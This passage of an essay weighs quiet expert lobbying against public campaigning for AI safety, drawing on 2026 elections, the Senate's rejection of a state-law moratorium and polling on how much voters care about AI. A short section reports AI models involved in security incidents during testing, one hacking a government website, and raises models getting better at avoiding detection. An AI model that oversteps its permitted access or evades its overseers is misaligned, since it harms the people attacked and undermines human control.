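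One critic, who works closely with people in French AI policy, doubted that CeSIA had caused even the results it partly claimed. Charbel-Raphael replied that the public can check, or will soon be able to check, the few results he attributes to CeSIA: the G7 amendments, the UNESCO section, a YouTube interview with Yoshua Bengio and a French opinion poll. The interview and the poll are visible work. The interview took CeSIA less than a day to arrange and has had more than 600,000 views. The poll found nine-to-one support for red lines, and CeSIA uses it in private briefings to assure political advisers that they can back the idea safely.

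The critic's more serious objection was that work done out of public view has no way to correct its mistakes. A bad public campaign attracts criticism and embarrasses its organisers, but a bad private briefing may convince an official that everyone worried about AI is a waste of time, and other groups will never find out why she stopped answering their emails. The critic also thought that trusted advisers have an incentive to avoid unwelcome subjects, and so end up slowing things down. Charbel-Raphael accepts that an adviser who never says what he believes risks becoming a sycophant. The critic wanted insiders to keep briefing officials but to explain openly what they think and why, so that their influence depends on being right rather than politically convenient.

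Another reader asked what would happen if the US government refused to cooperate until 2028. Charbel-Raphael had already conceded that much of CeSIA's strategy would then have to wait, so the reader suggested a more flexible one. Charbel-Raphael's main answer is that people with access to the White House should make briefing it a priority. The events of May 2026 show how uncertain this approach is, but the order of 2 June suggests it isn't hopeless.

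### Policy asks that go out of date

Leicht's central argument is that nobody yet knows which AI safety policies will be most useful, so advocates have to keep changing their requests. A few dozen specialists can do this in an afternoon, but he argues that a movement can't, because its members joined for a particular demand and many will regard a new one as a betrayal. He compares such a movement to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons around a single policy and won. Nobody could transfer that support to another cause afterwards, as the UK Independence Party's weak results showed.

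He gives two examples of demands that have aged badly. The first is a pause at the level of GPT-4. When the pause letter appeared, this limit applied to future models. Companies have since released many systems more capable than GPT-4, so a government that imposed the same limit today would have to make them withdraw products that millions of people use.

The second is a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute, where compute means the amount of calculation. An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about:

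6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, including safety testing and incident reporting. Reaching that threshold would take about a month on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

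But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose better methods halve the operations needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model at the threshold with 1.25 × 10^24 operations, and the rule would not cover the new model. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds, which adds nothing to the training total. Leicht cites this shift, the growing importance of the later stages of training, and the competitiveness of Chinese models as reasons policies need revision.

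One weakness in this argument is that experts and officials put the 10^25 threshold into European law without any mass movement demanding it, so working through them can also produce a rule that goes out of date. However, the European Commission can change the number without a new act of parliament, and Leicht thinks a movement would make that kind of quiet adjustment harder.

The strength of Leicht's argument also depends on what advocates want. It is strong for those who want a series of technical rules, but much weaker for those who want a halt. Transparency rules and whistleblower protections need careful drafting, and he is probably right that they won't draw large protests. A demand to stop building more capable AI is much simpler, and it doesn't become obsolete when engineers find a cheaper training method. Protesters could support it without defining "more capable", though the eventual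 law would need a definition. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions.

He anticipates the suggestion that a movement could demand "AI safety" and leave the details to experts. In his view, a politician who wants the movement's votes would then choose whichever AI law was easiest to pass. If supporters can't tell a useful law from a useless one, she can expect the same reward for either.

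### Progress that nobody can see

Leicht argues that an AI safety movement would cling to its policy demands after they had stopped being useful, because it would have no other way to measure success. If the chance of extinction this century fell from 10% to 5%, nobody would see or feel the difference. Leicht contrasts this with road safety, where campaigners can count deaths. If a seatbelt law doesn't reduce deaths enough, they can turn to car design or speed limits, and their supporters will understand the change because the goal is still fewer deaths.

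A visible victory can also be less useful than it looks. If companies stopped releasing their most advanced models to the public, supporters might celebrate, but the companies could keep using those models internally, where outsiders would know less about them. Leicht warns that this could be counterproductive.

Some relevant events have become easier to see since he wrote. AFP reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026, and that an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website. A movement could demand fewer such incidents, but the number reported is a much worse measure than road deaths. Governments record nearly every fatal crash, while reported AI incidents might fall only because companies disclosed less or their models got better at avoiding detection. A year without incidents would also be weak evidence about the chance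 of a catastrophe.

Experts can also drift from their purpose. One of Charbel-Raphael's main measures of success is how often official documents that affect AI policy cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials mostly adopt language they already found acceptable, so an organisation that tries to maximise citations will learn to recommend what governments were about to say anyway. Charbel-Raphael takes this criticism seriously. It weakens the third claim as an argument for expert work, because private advisers can drift in this way and fewer people would notice. Their advantage is that a small organisation can change direction quickly once somebody notices.

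### Credibility and its enemies

Leicht believes AI safety has two political assets: high credibility among experts and public support that nobody organised. He warns that a popular movement could damage both, because other causes might capture it, opponents might dismiss its support as astroturfing, and officials might associate sober researchers with its most extreme members.

He argues that credibility is easy to lose because few people know the case for catastrophic risk in detail, so most officials will judge the whole field by whatever they have heard about it. He recalls how much AI safety suffered from its links with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor whose business collapsed in 2022, though those links got far less press coverage than a visible protest would.

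However, opponents have attacked the experts even without a mass movement. In a letter sent a year before Leicht's essay, Cruz treated RAND's quiet help with the executive order as evidence of improper influence. He pointed out that Matheny helped to oversee Anthropic as a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that RAND had received $16 million for work on AI risk from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks had attacked the same foundation's funding. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks and realise the benefits of AI.

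The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) later described how Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, had brought in Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre. Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, provided almost all of the centre's money. Buchanan became one of the architects of the limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. He told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The article says that these ties don't prove that donors dictated anybody's views. Working quietly protects experts from embarrassing allies, but it also gives their opponents something to expose. This story was damaging largely because the arrangement had been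 out of sight until a freedom of information request revealed it.

### Do insiders make companies look safe?

Activists also complain that experts who work for or with AI companies contribute to "safetywashing". A company employs respected safety researchers and points to them when legislators ask whether it is being careful, while building more powerful systems as fast as before. De Simone, who began his career in environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners learned not to trust industry after companies such as Exxon lied about fossil fuels. He thinks some people in AI safety still divide the companies into good and bad, although all of them are in the same race.

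The complaint can also apply to outside testers. The Associated Press reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluation firms, but that the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. Governments may also become dependent on the companies. According to techUK, Britain's new AI biosecurity programme will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. This might make ministers more reluctant to confront either company.

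Defenders of working inside AI companies reply that it has changed what the companies do. Transformer credits safety researchers at the leading companies with winning a significant share of computing power for alignment research. It adds that the industry's respect for safety makes researchers quick to criticise a company whose safeguards look inadequate. If the most careful employees resigned, the company would presumably carry on with less careful ones. People who resign may also be taken more seriously because of where they worked. The Associated Press notes that Trump made a series of policy changes after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

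The reply is more convincing about research than about speed. Extra computing power helps if the research succeeds, but it isn't evidence that any company has slowed down. A better example of restraint is Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model because hackers might use it against critical infrastructure. But the decision was voluntary, and it gave Anthropic a reputation for responsibility. That reputation does harm if governments would have imposed binding rules sooner on a company that looked reckless, but neither side has good evidence on whether they would have.

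## The argument for going to the public

Holly Elmore came to AI risk from animal advocacy, where some charities attack meat companies and others work with them. She thinks the attacks help the second group negotiate, because companies are more willing to make promises when refusing would hurt them more. In 2023 she argued that people worried about AI were neglecting the confrontational half of this approach. She now runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue.

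Arguments like hers have five premises. The first is that companies have more money than experts, so experts lose unless they have voters behind them. The second is that pressure from voters changes how legislators vote. The third and fourth are that ordinary people can understand the danger and that there is still time to reach them. The fifth is that AI companies need everyone's consent because they are imposing a risk on everyone. If one of the first four is false, outreach may fail, but the fifth, a moral premise, would still give campaigners a reason to speak.

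### Elmore's case for a pause

Some of Elmore's reasons are practical. Campaigning needs different skills from research, so it can recruit people who would otherwise do nothing about AI, and protests and open letters cost little. Campaigners don't have to draft the law either, because they can tell legislators what it should achieve and leave them to debate the wording. She also expects public anger to help insiders. Groups that tested AI models in 2023 had to worry that companies would cut off their access. She argued that if the public distrusted the companies enough, the companies might beg to be tested.

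She chose the word "pause" because it is hard to misunderstand. "Align AI" is too subtle for a slogan, and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. A pause would also stop many present harms from getting worse, so people with other worries could support it.

Elmore admits that the campaign could go wrong. If Donald Trump called for a pause, his opponents might reject the idea overnight, and she sees no sure way to prevent that. There is also a technical problem called overhang. If governments limited the computing power that companies may use for training, researchers could still keep improving their methods. Once the limit ended or somebody broke it, the next big training run would combine years of better methods with far more computing power, and the new model might suddenly be much more capable than any earlier one. Elmore answers that governments could raise the limit in small, scheduled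 steps. That might work, but a limit that rises on a schedule is a more complicated demand than a pause.

### Industry money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Its main opponent is Public First, a network that wants stricter safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

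Public First probably spent more than its opponent, Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and gives Public First's own figure of over $63 million. The tracker Tech Influence Watch found $79 million from all AI super PACs in House and Senate races, less than those two figures combined, so the counts don't cover the same things. Part of the industry paid for the experts' side, so whichever side spent more, the 2026 elections weren't a contest between a rich industry and poor experts.

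The table shows some of the races the two networks entered. The sums are for the whole election cycle, and all the contests except the New York primary took place in November.

| Race | Leading the Future and its allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary (June) | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
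| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

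Leading the Future has a better overall record than Public First. Of the 48 congressional candidates it backed, 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Backing candidates who were going to win anyway may earn their goodwill, but their wins are not evidence that money changes elections.

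The New York primary is the best case for the premise. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much on his behalf. However, Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The attack may even have made Bores better known. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the pro-regulation group Encode, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, though Calvin has an obvious interest in saying so. But the victory was certainly expensive for Leading the Future, because Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

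In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The result looks like a defeat for industry money, but Graham might have lost even if the AI industry had stayed out of the race. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a national swing that carried Democrats to victory in many places they had never expected to win.

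In the wire report that NDTV Profit carried, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would fear voters on AI much more than they feared pro-AI spending. His prediction supports the premise, though much of the anger he had in mind was about data centres. Companies can still use money to influence lawmakers quietly after an election. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a company that has won over a few senators can block a law much more easily than its opponents can pass one. But the spending may not get donors the policies they want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

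So the November results support only a limited version of the first premise. Money couldn't save an unpopular cause in a bad year for its party. The results don't show how experts would have done without voters, because in 2026 the experts had help from both angry voters and an AI company's money.

### The Senate vote of 99 to 1

The usual example of popular pressure changing votes is the Senate's rejection of a ban on state AI laws. Republicans had proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years and put the ban in Trump's budget bill, which could pass without Democratic votes. Because Senate rules limit such bills to budget matters, Senator Ted Cruz changed the proposal to deny federal grants for broadband or AI infrastructure to states that regulated AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

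The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Hours before the vote, it looked as though the ban might survive, and Cruz voted for removal only once he knew he had lost. The Texas Tribune (2025) had reported that most of the 47 Democrats wanted the ban out. If all of them voted that way, opponents needed four of the 53 Republicans. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee could be the fourth.

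Blackburn disliked the ban because it threatened Tennessee's laws protecting children and musicians. Over the final weekend she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and was meant to exempt such laws. On Monday night she abandoned the compromise and joined a Democrat, Maria Cantwell, in moving to strike the ban entirely.

Very different people had been pressing for this. According to Inside Privacy, opponents of the ban included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. The governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended their right to make their own laws. Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to suicide, wrote that the ban would let companies sell dangerous products without accountability (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from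 GOP bill after complaints from states*). Other groups warned states that they could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband fund, which was far larger than the $500 million set aside for AI, according to Axios (2025). The conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies.

Hardly anybody mentioned extinction, and even groups that worry about catastrophic risk talked about other issues. Encode's statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* was about deepfake pornography and fraud. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that campaigns for AI safeguards, also signed a letter with Common Sense Media that asked Congress to protect children and families. Americans for Responsible Innovation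 also helped organise a petition, and Axios (2025) reported that it had more than 25,000 signatures a month before the vote.

Yet these groups contributed a good deal to the outcome. When Blackburn made her deal with Cruz, the legal research group LawAI published an analysis showing that the text might not protect the laws she cared about. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that advocacy groups sent the analysis to the Senate's leaders while Bannon and Davis were calling her office, and it gives AI safety groups "a lot of credit" for the outcome. That seems fair, but the credit is for organising and legal analysis, and it is much harder to credit public fear of catastrophe.

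The episode also doesn't isolate the effect of popular pressure. LawAI's analysis was expert work. A phone call from Bannon to a senator's office is private persuasion too, although she would take it because of his audience. No published record shows how many voters called Blackburn, or whether their calls influenced her more than the flaw in the text did. Most likely, she needed both a reason to leave the deal and some assurance that her own side would thank her for it.

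Leicht thinks the opposition succeeded because senators believed it was genuine, and the ban's supporters had no good reply. He argues that senators care about 5,000 callers mainly because they may represent many more voters who haven't called. If safety donors had spent the previous year building a right-wing movement against AI, he argues, the ban's supporters could have traced the calls back to those donors and told senators to ignore the opposition. PauseAI had campaigned against the ban, but he thinks its part was too small compared with Bannon's to make senators doubt that the opposition was genuine.

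His account of how senators read public opinion is persuasive, but the opposition was less spontaneous than it looked. Three non-profits organised the petition, and Davis told people whom to call. Cruz tried to discredit his opponents by blaming "outside interests", and then named China, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" among those who hated the ban. This failed, probably because so many of the opponents were Republican governors and legislators. A coalition that broad is hard to dismiss even when it is obviously organised, so the range of people who opposed the ban may have mattered more than whether they acted spontaneously.

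### Pre-emption since the vote

Supporters of pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, lost the vote but soon tried again. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new language by November 2025. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

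The threat of a lawsuit can affect a state law, even though an executive order can't repeal one. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy group's complaint that the new law drops important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law that year despite an industry request for a veto.

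Congress then took up a narrower form of pre-emption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan in June. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. It would stop states from placing new duties on those developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

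Encode and its partners collected more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, asking her not to cosponsor a ban on state AI laws. She introduced the bill anyway. But on 19 November, two weeks after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, she proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The petition may have helped a little, but the timing suggests that the election mattered more, since Trahan no longer needed a Republican majority to agree with her.

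This is in one way better evidence for the second premise than the 99 to 1 vote, because it concerns rules for the most advanced models and voters had just told pollsters that AI mattered to them. It is worse in another, because Democrats won for many reasons and Trahan's revised bill is still only a proposal.

### ControlAI's combined method

Petitions usually reach legislators without anyone to explain them. ControlAI tries to provide the explanation as well as the letters. Its staff brief legislators individually about the danger of superintelligent AI and ask them to publicly support binding rules, and its website helps citizens write to their own representatives about the same danger. The letters give a member of parliament a reason to accept a briefing, after which the member can answer them.

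ControlAI itself reported most of these results, including the count of more than 140 lawmakers briefed. Its claim that over 100 British parliamentarians have backed its campaign is easier to check, because supporters signed a public statement. But signing a statement is much less politically risky than voting against one's party, and neither figure shows whether the letters had any effect beyond that of the meetings. ControlAI holds enough meetings that it could test this fairly by briefing two similar groups of legislators and organising letters to only one of them.

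### Can ordinary people understand the danger?

MIRI turned to the public when its leaders concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In that case, the best remaining hope was an international agreement to stop developing advanced AI, and no government would accept the sacrifices this required if its voters thought the danger was science fiction. The friendly reception of the 2023 statements also suggested that people outside the field would listen.

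Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was MIRI's largest attempt to persuade the public. Leicht took the title as an early sign of how a movement would simplify the issue. He thinks the full arguments about loss of control are too complicated to hold a movement together, so its leaders would have to rely on very simple claims or on other grievances, such as jobs and dislike of technology companies.

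There is a little evidence that the book changed minds. The clearest case is Representative Greg Casar, the leader of the House progressives, whom it reportedly persuaded. After the election, he called on the new majority to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Other politicians have also started to mention extinction, but not necessarily because of the book. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did so in his victory speech, but he was quoting warnings from technology executives. By then, AI systems had also carried out several widely reported hacks, which may have influenced politicians too. Sales figures wouldn't show how many people the book persuaded, because many buyers of such a book already agree with it. No major power has adopted the shutdown that MIRI wants.

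Polls don't show much understanding either. Elmore cites YouGov surveys from just after the 2023 pause letter, in which 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. When Rethink Priorities, a research group, repeated the question, it found 51% support. That is high for a drastic policy, but people can support a pause without being able to explain its purpose.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to follow complex subjects. But Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects an alliance with wider anti-AI groups to fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the situation. He gives arguments about data centres' water use as an example.

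They may both be right, because a voter doesn't need to understand everything. It is easy to explain the basic worry that companies are trying to build machines more capable than people and don't know how to control them. A voter who understands this can sensibly ask the companies to prove their systems safe first, but can't tell from it whether a threshold of 10^26 operations is too high. The premise therefore strongly supports a campaign to stop or slow development, but only weakly supports one about technical rules, where voters would have to trust somebody else's judgement.

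### Consent to a shared risk

Elmore also has a reason for warning the public that doesn't depend on results. She would feel wrong withholding the warning unless researchers were about to solve the problem in a way that required secrecy. People need permission to gamble with lives other than their own, and an AI catastrophe could kill people who have never used the technology or been asked for their permission.

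Taken literally, the principle that people must consent to the risks imposed on them demands too much. Airlines don't get permission from everyone who lives under their routes, and a rule that let any one person refuse would prohibit much of modern life. In a democracy, people usually consent to shared risks through their representatives. That weaker standard still supports outreach, since voters can't hold representatives responsible for a risk that neither group has heard of.

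The argument from consent does not support every kind of outreach. It implies a duty to inform people, whereas campaigners for a halt try to persuade them. If a voter learns that the median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, and still wants AI developed for the new medicines, a campaigner who believes in consent should respect her decision. Delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as patients who would have lived if a cure had come sooner. A national vote also can't provide everyone's consent, because Americans can't consent for Kenyans, who would die in the same catastrophe.

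The duty to inform people also depends partly on the results. A doctor should tell a patient the truth even if the patient then makes a bad decision, because the patient bears the risk. But a public warning that made governments race to build AI would increase the danger to everyone, including people who never heard the warning. Anyone who believes outreach has that effect could reasonably say that the duty to protect people comes before the duty to inform them. If outreach merely achieves nothing, however, the duty to inform them remains.

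### Is there time?

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which he says changed the public's mind very quickly. A small group formed the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787. Its members put pressure on Parliament and campaigned among the public, much as ControlAI now tries to do. They faced an industry deeply embedded in the economy.

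Miller is right about public opinion. By 1792, five years after the committee began, Parliament had received more than 500 petitions, and the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually. But the House of Lords stalled, and war with revolutionary France made popular campaigns look dangerous. Parliament did not prohibit the trade until 1807, and slavery lasted about three decades longer in the British colonies. If outreach on AI began in 2023 and followed the same timetable, the public would be won over by 2028 and the law would pass in 2043. Many people who fear a catastrophe expect the decisive AI systems to arrive well before then.

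Campaigners today can hope to move faster. The ban on state AI laws went from proposal to defeat in about two months. But its opponents only had to block a proposal, while a pause requires governments to act together. Britain could prohibit its own ships from carrying slaves whatever France did, whereas companies elsewhere could continue developing AI if one country halted alone.

Social Change Lab sees the speed of AI development as a reason to build a movement. In a 2025 report quoted by Transformer, its researchers called existing advocacy slow-moving and "disconnected from broader public energy", and argued that movements may be especially suited to a technology that develops fast and unpredictably. Leicht, by contrast, thinks movements are too slow to change their demands. Rogers, who co-wrote the report, points to the climate movement, where some groups try to change how the public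 thinks while others buy shares in energy companies or campaign for particular candidates. That variety lets a movement respond to events without every member changing course. Rogers says this works because all the groups want to limit warming. People with complaints about AI have no such common goal yet, and she isn't sure they could agree on one. The report also had to argue from what movements could do, because no AI movement in 2025 was large enough for anyone to measure its effects.

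Even ordinary regulation looks slow. At a panel in December 2026, Republican Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia and the head of a privacy group both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia also objected to the FRONTIER Act's original plan to block new state rules for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

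## How outreach changes which AI risks get attention

Most people who answer polls already want governments to control AI. Campaigners have more trouble with salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others.

In an invented district of 100 voters, 70 want a law that makes companies test advanced AI before release, and 20 oppose it. If all 100 choose their representative by her record on prices, she can vote against the law without losing any votes. A campaign that raises support from 70 to 80 doesn't change that. But if six of the supporters would switch to her opponent over the law, voting against it would shrink her margin by 12 votes, which is enough to lose many seats.

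### Quiet issues and fading ones

In his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained who tends to win on issues that voters ignore. He studied how several European countries and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters cared about the subject, so politicians and journalists relied on people who understood it, mostly managers, who usually got the rules they wanted. Their advantage shrank when the subject became prominent, because politicians then had to think about how voters would react.

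Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They expect American policy to favour the industry unless large numbers of people mobilise, and cite the success of the cryptocurrency lobby. The phone calls that stopped Trump's executive order in May 2026 fit this expectation well. However, experts on catastrophic risk also benefit when the public isn't paying attention. CeSIA got its section on AI behaviour into a UNESCO draft when hardly anyone outside the drafting process was following it. If the draft had been in the news, industry lobbyists would presumably have taken more interest in it.

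Public attention also fades. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts worry about a problem for years while the public ignores it, until a dramatic event alarms people and they become enthusiastic about solving it. Then they learn how expensive a solution would be and what they would have to give up. Many get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. Downs added that the agencies and programmes created during the enthusiastic phase often survive the loss of interest.

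Terrorism is an extreme case of fading public concern. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that it was their top concern. In August 2026, fewer than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). But the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, still exists. For a campaign on AI, a few months of intense attention could therefore be worth more than years of mild concern, provided somebody has a bill ready when the attention comes.

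### Where AI ranks

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presented a survey that looked for the groups closest to taking civic action on AI, which the non-profit wants to mobilise. In June 2025 Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. Yet only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that in this survey and others around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI.

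Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the CAIS statement and the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, particularly that of Adam Raine, whose death led to a lawsuit.

This is decent evidence that the widely publicised appeals of 2023 didn't lead many people to look for more information. But two search phrases are a crude measure, since somebody frightened by the CAIS statement might have typed "is AI dangerous" instead. Search figures are also usually relative to the busiest term or week, so one big spike makes everything else look flat. Two of the paper's four authors work for Seismic, which found in its own tests that messages about jobs and children did better than messages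 about extinction.

By autumn 2026, AI had become an ordinary election issue, though not a leading one. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, the top issue. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and slightly ahead of the environment. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans, a 20-point gap that is much smaller than the 51-point gap on the environment.

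Such ratings tend to be high because voters don't have to choose between issues. Pew's figures imply that the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important. AI's possible share is smaller when voters have to choose. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), voters named the one issue that mattered most to their decision. The cost of living got 48%, democratic norms 26% and immigration 13%, which left at most 13% for everything else, including AI. Pew also asked voters what they most wanted candidates to talk about. Financial Express' *US midterms 2026* reports that 29% gave an economic answer, 9% mentioned government ethics and reform, and 7% mentioned immigration. No subject besides the economy ranked above ethics, so AI can't have had more than 9%.

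AP-NORC polling gives the clearest view of the gap between public support for controlling AI and the priority people give it. About eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports that when AP-NORC asked registered voters what the next Congress should treat as a high priority, only about four in ten chose new laws on AI, compared with eight in ten for living costs and seven in ten for ending the war with Iran. The second poll surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October and had a margin of error of 3.9 points, according to Fakti.bg's *Americans want Congress to cut spending and end war*.

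Other polls put AI higher. In a September poll by Emerson, AI regulation was among the main factors in voters' decisions, along with the war, jobs and petrol prices, according to *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a guide to the midterms in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena. The British research firm Public First, which shares its name with the American campaign network, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The five-year horizon probably favoured AI, since people can think AI will matter a great deal in 2031 and still vote on petrol prices this year.

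None of these polls measures how important catastrophic risk is to voters, which is a bigger problem for campaigners. "AI" also covers jobs, chatbots and data centres. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% of voters said that limiting the construction of data centres was very important or the most important issue, nearly the same share as Pew found for AI as a whole. Pew also found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support data centres near them, while 8% like such leaders. Much of the importance voters give to AI may therefore come from concerns about electricity, noise and land. A pollster could easily check this by listing extinction, job loss and data centres as separate issues.

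### The crowding-out claim

If AI gets a limited share of attention, the different risks of AI may have to compete for it. Crowding out is attention to one risk reducing the attention or resources given to another. Researchers who study present harms have accused campaigners of it since 2023. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, said that year that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones shifts money and legislators' attention. Their case has four steps:

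1. Warnings about extinction have drawn a lot of attention to catastrophic risk.
2. Attention, money and officials' time are limited, and much of what catastrophic risk gains comes out of the share for present harms.
3. Governments and donors therefore do less about present harms than they otherwise would have.
4. This is a bad exchange, because the present harms are real and the catastrophe is speculative.

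The search data cast some doubt on the claim about attention, at least for the general public. Politicians did notice, as Chuck Schumer's question about p(doom) showed. The claim that this attention is taken away from present harms needs more support than critics usually give it. People who start reading about AI might read less about football, or a story on extinction might lead them to one on deepfakes. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely will also reject the last step, even if all the others are true, because she would want some resources to move. Much of the dispute about distraction is therefore about how big the risks are.

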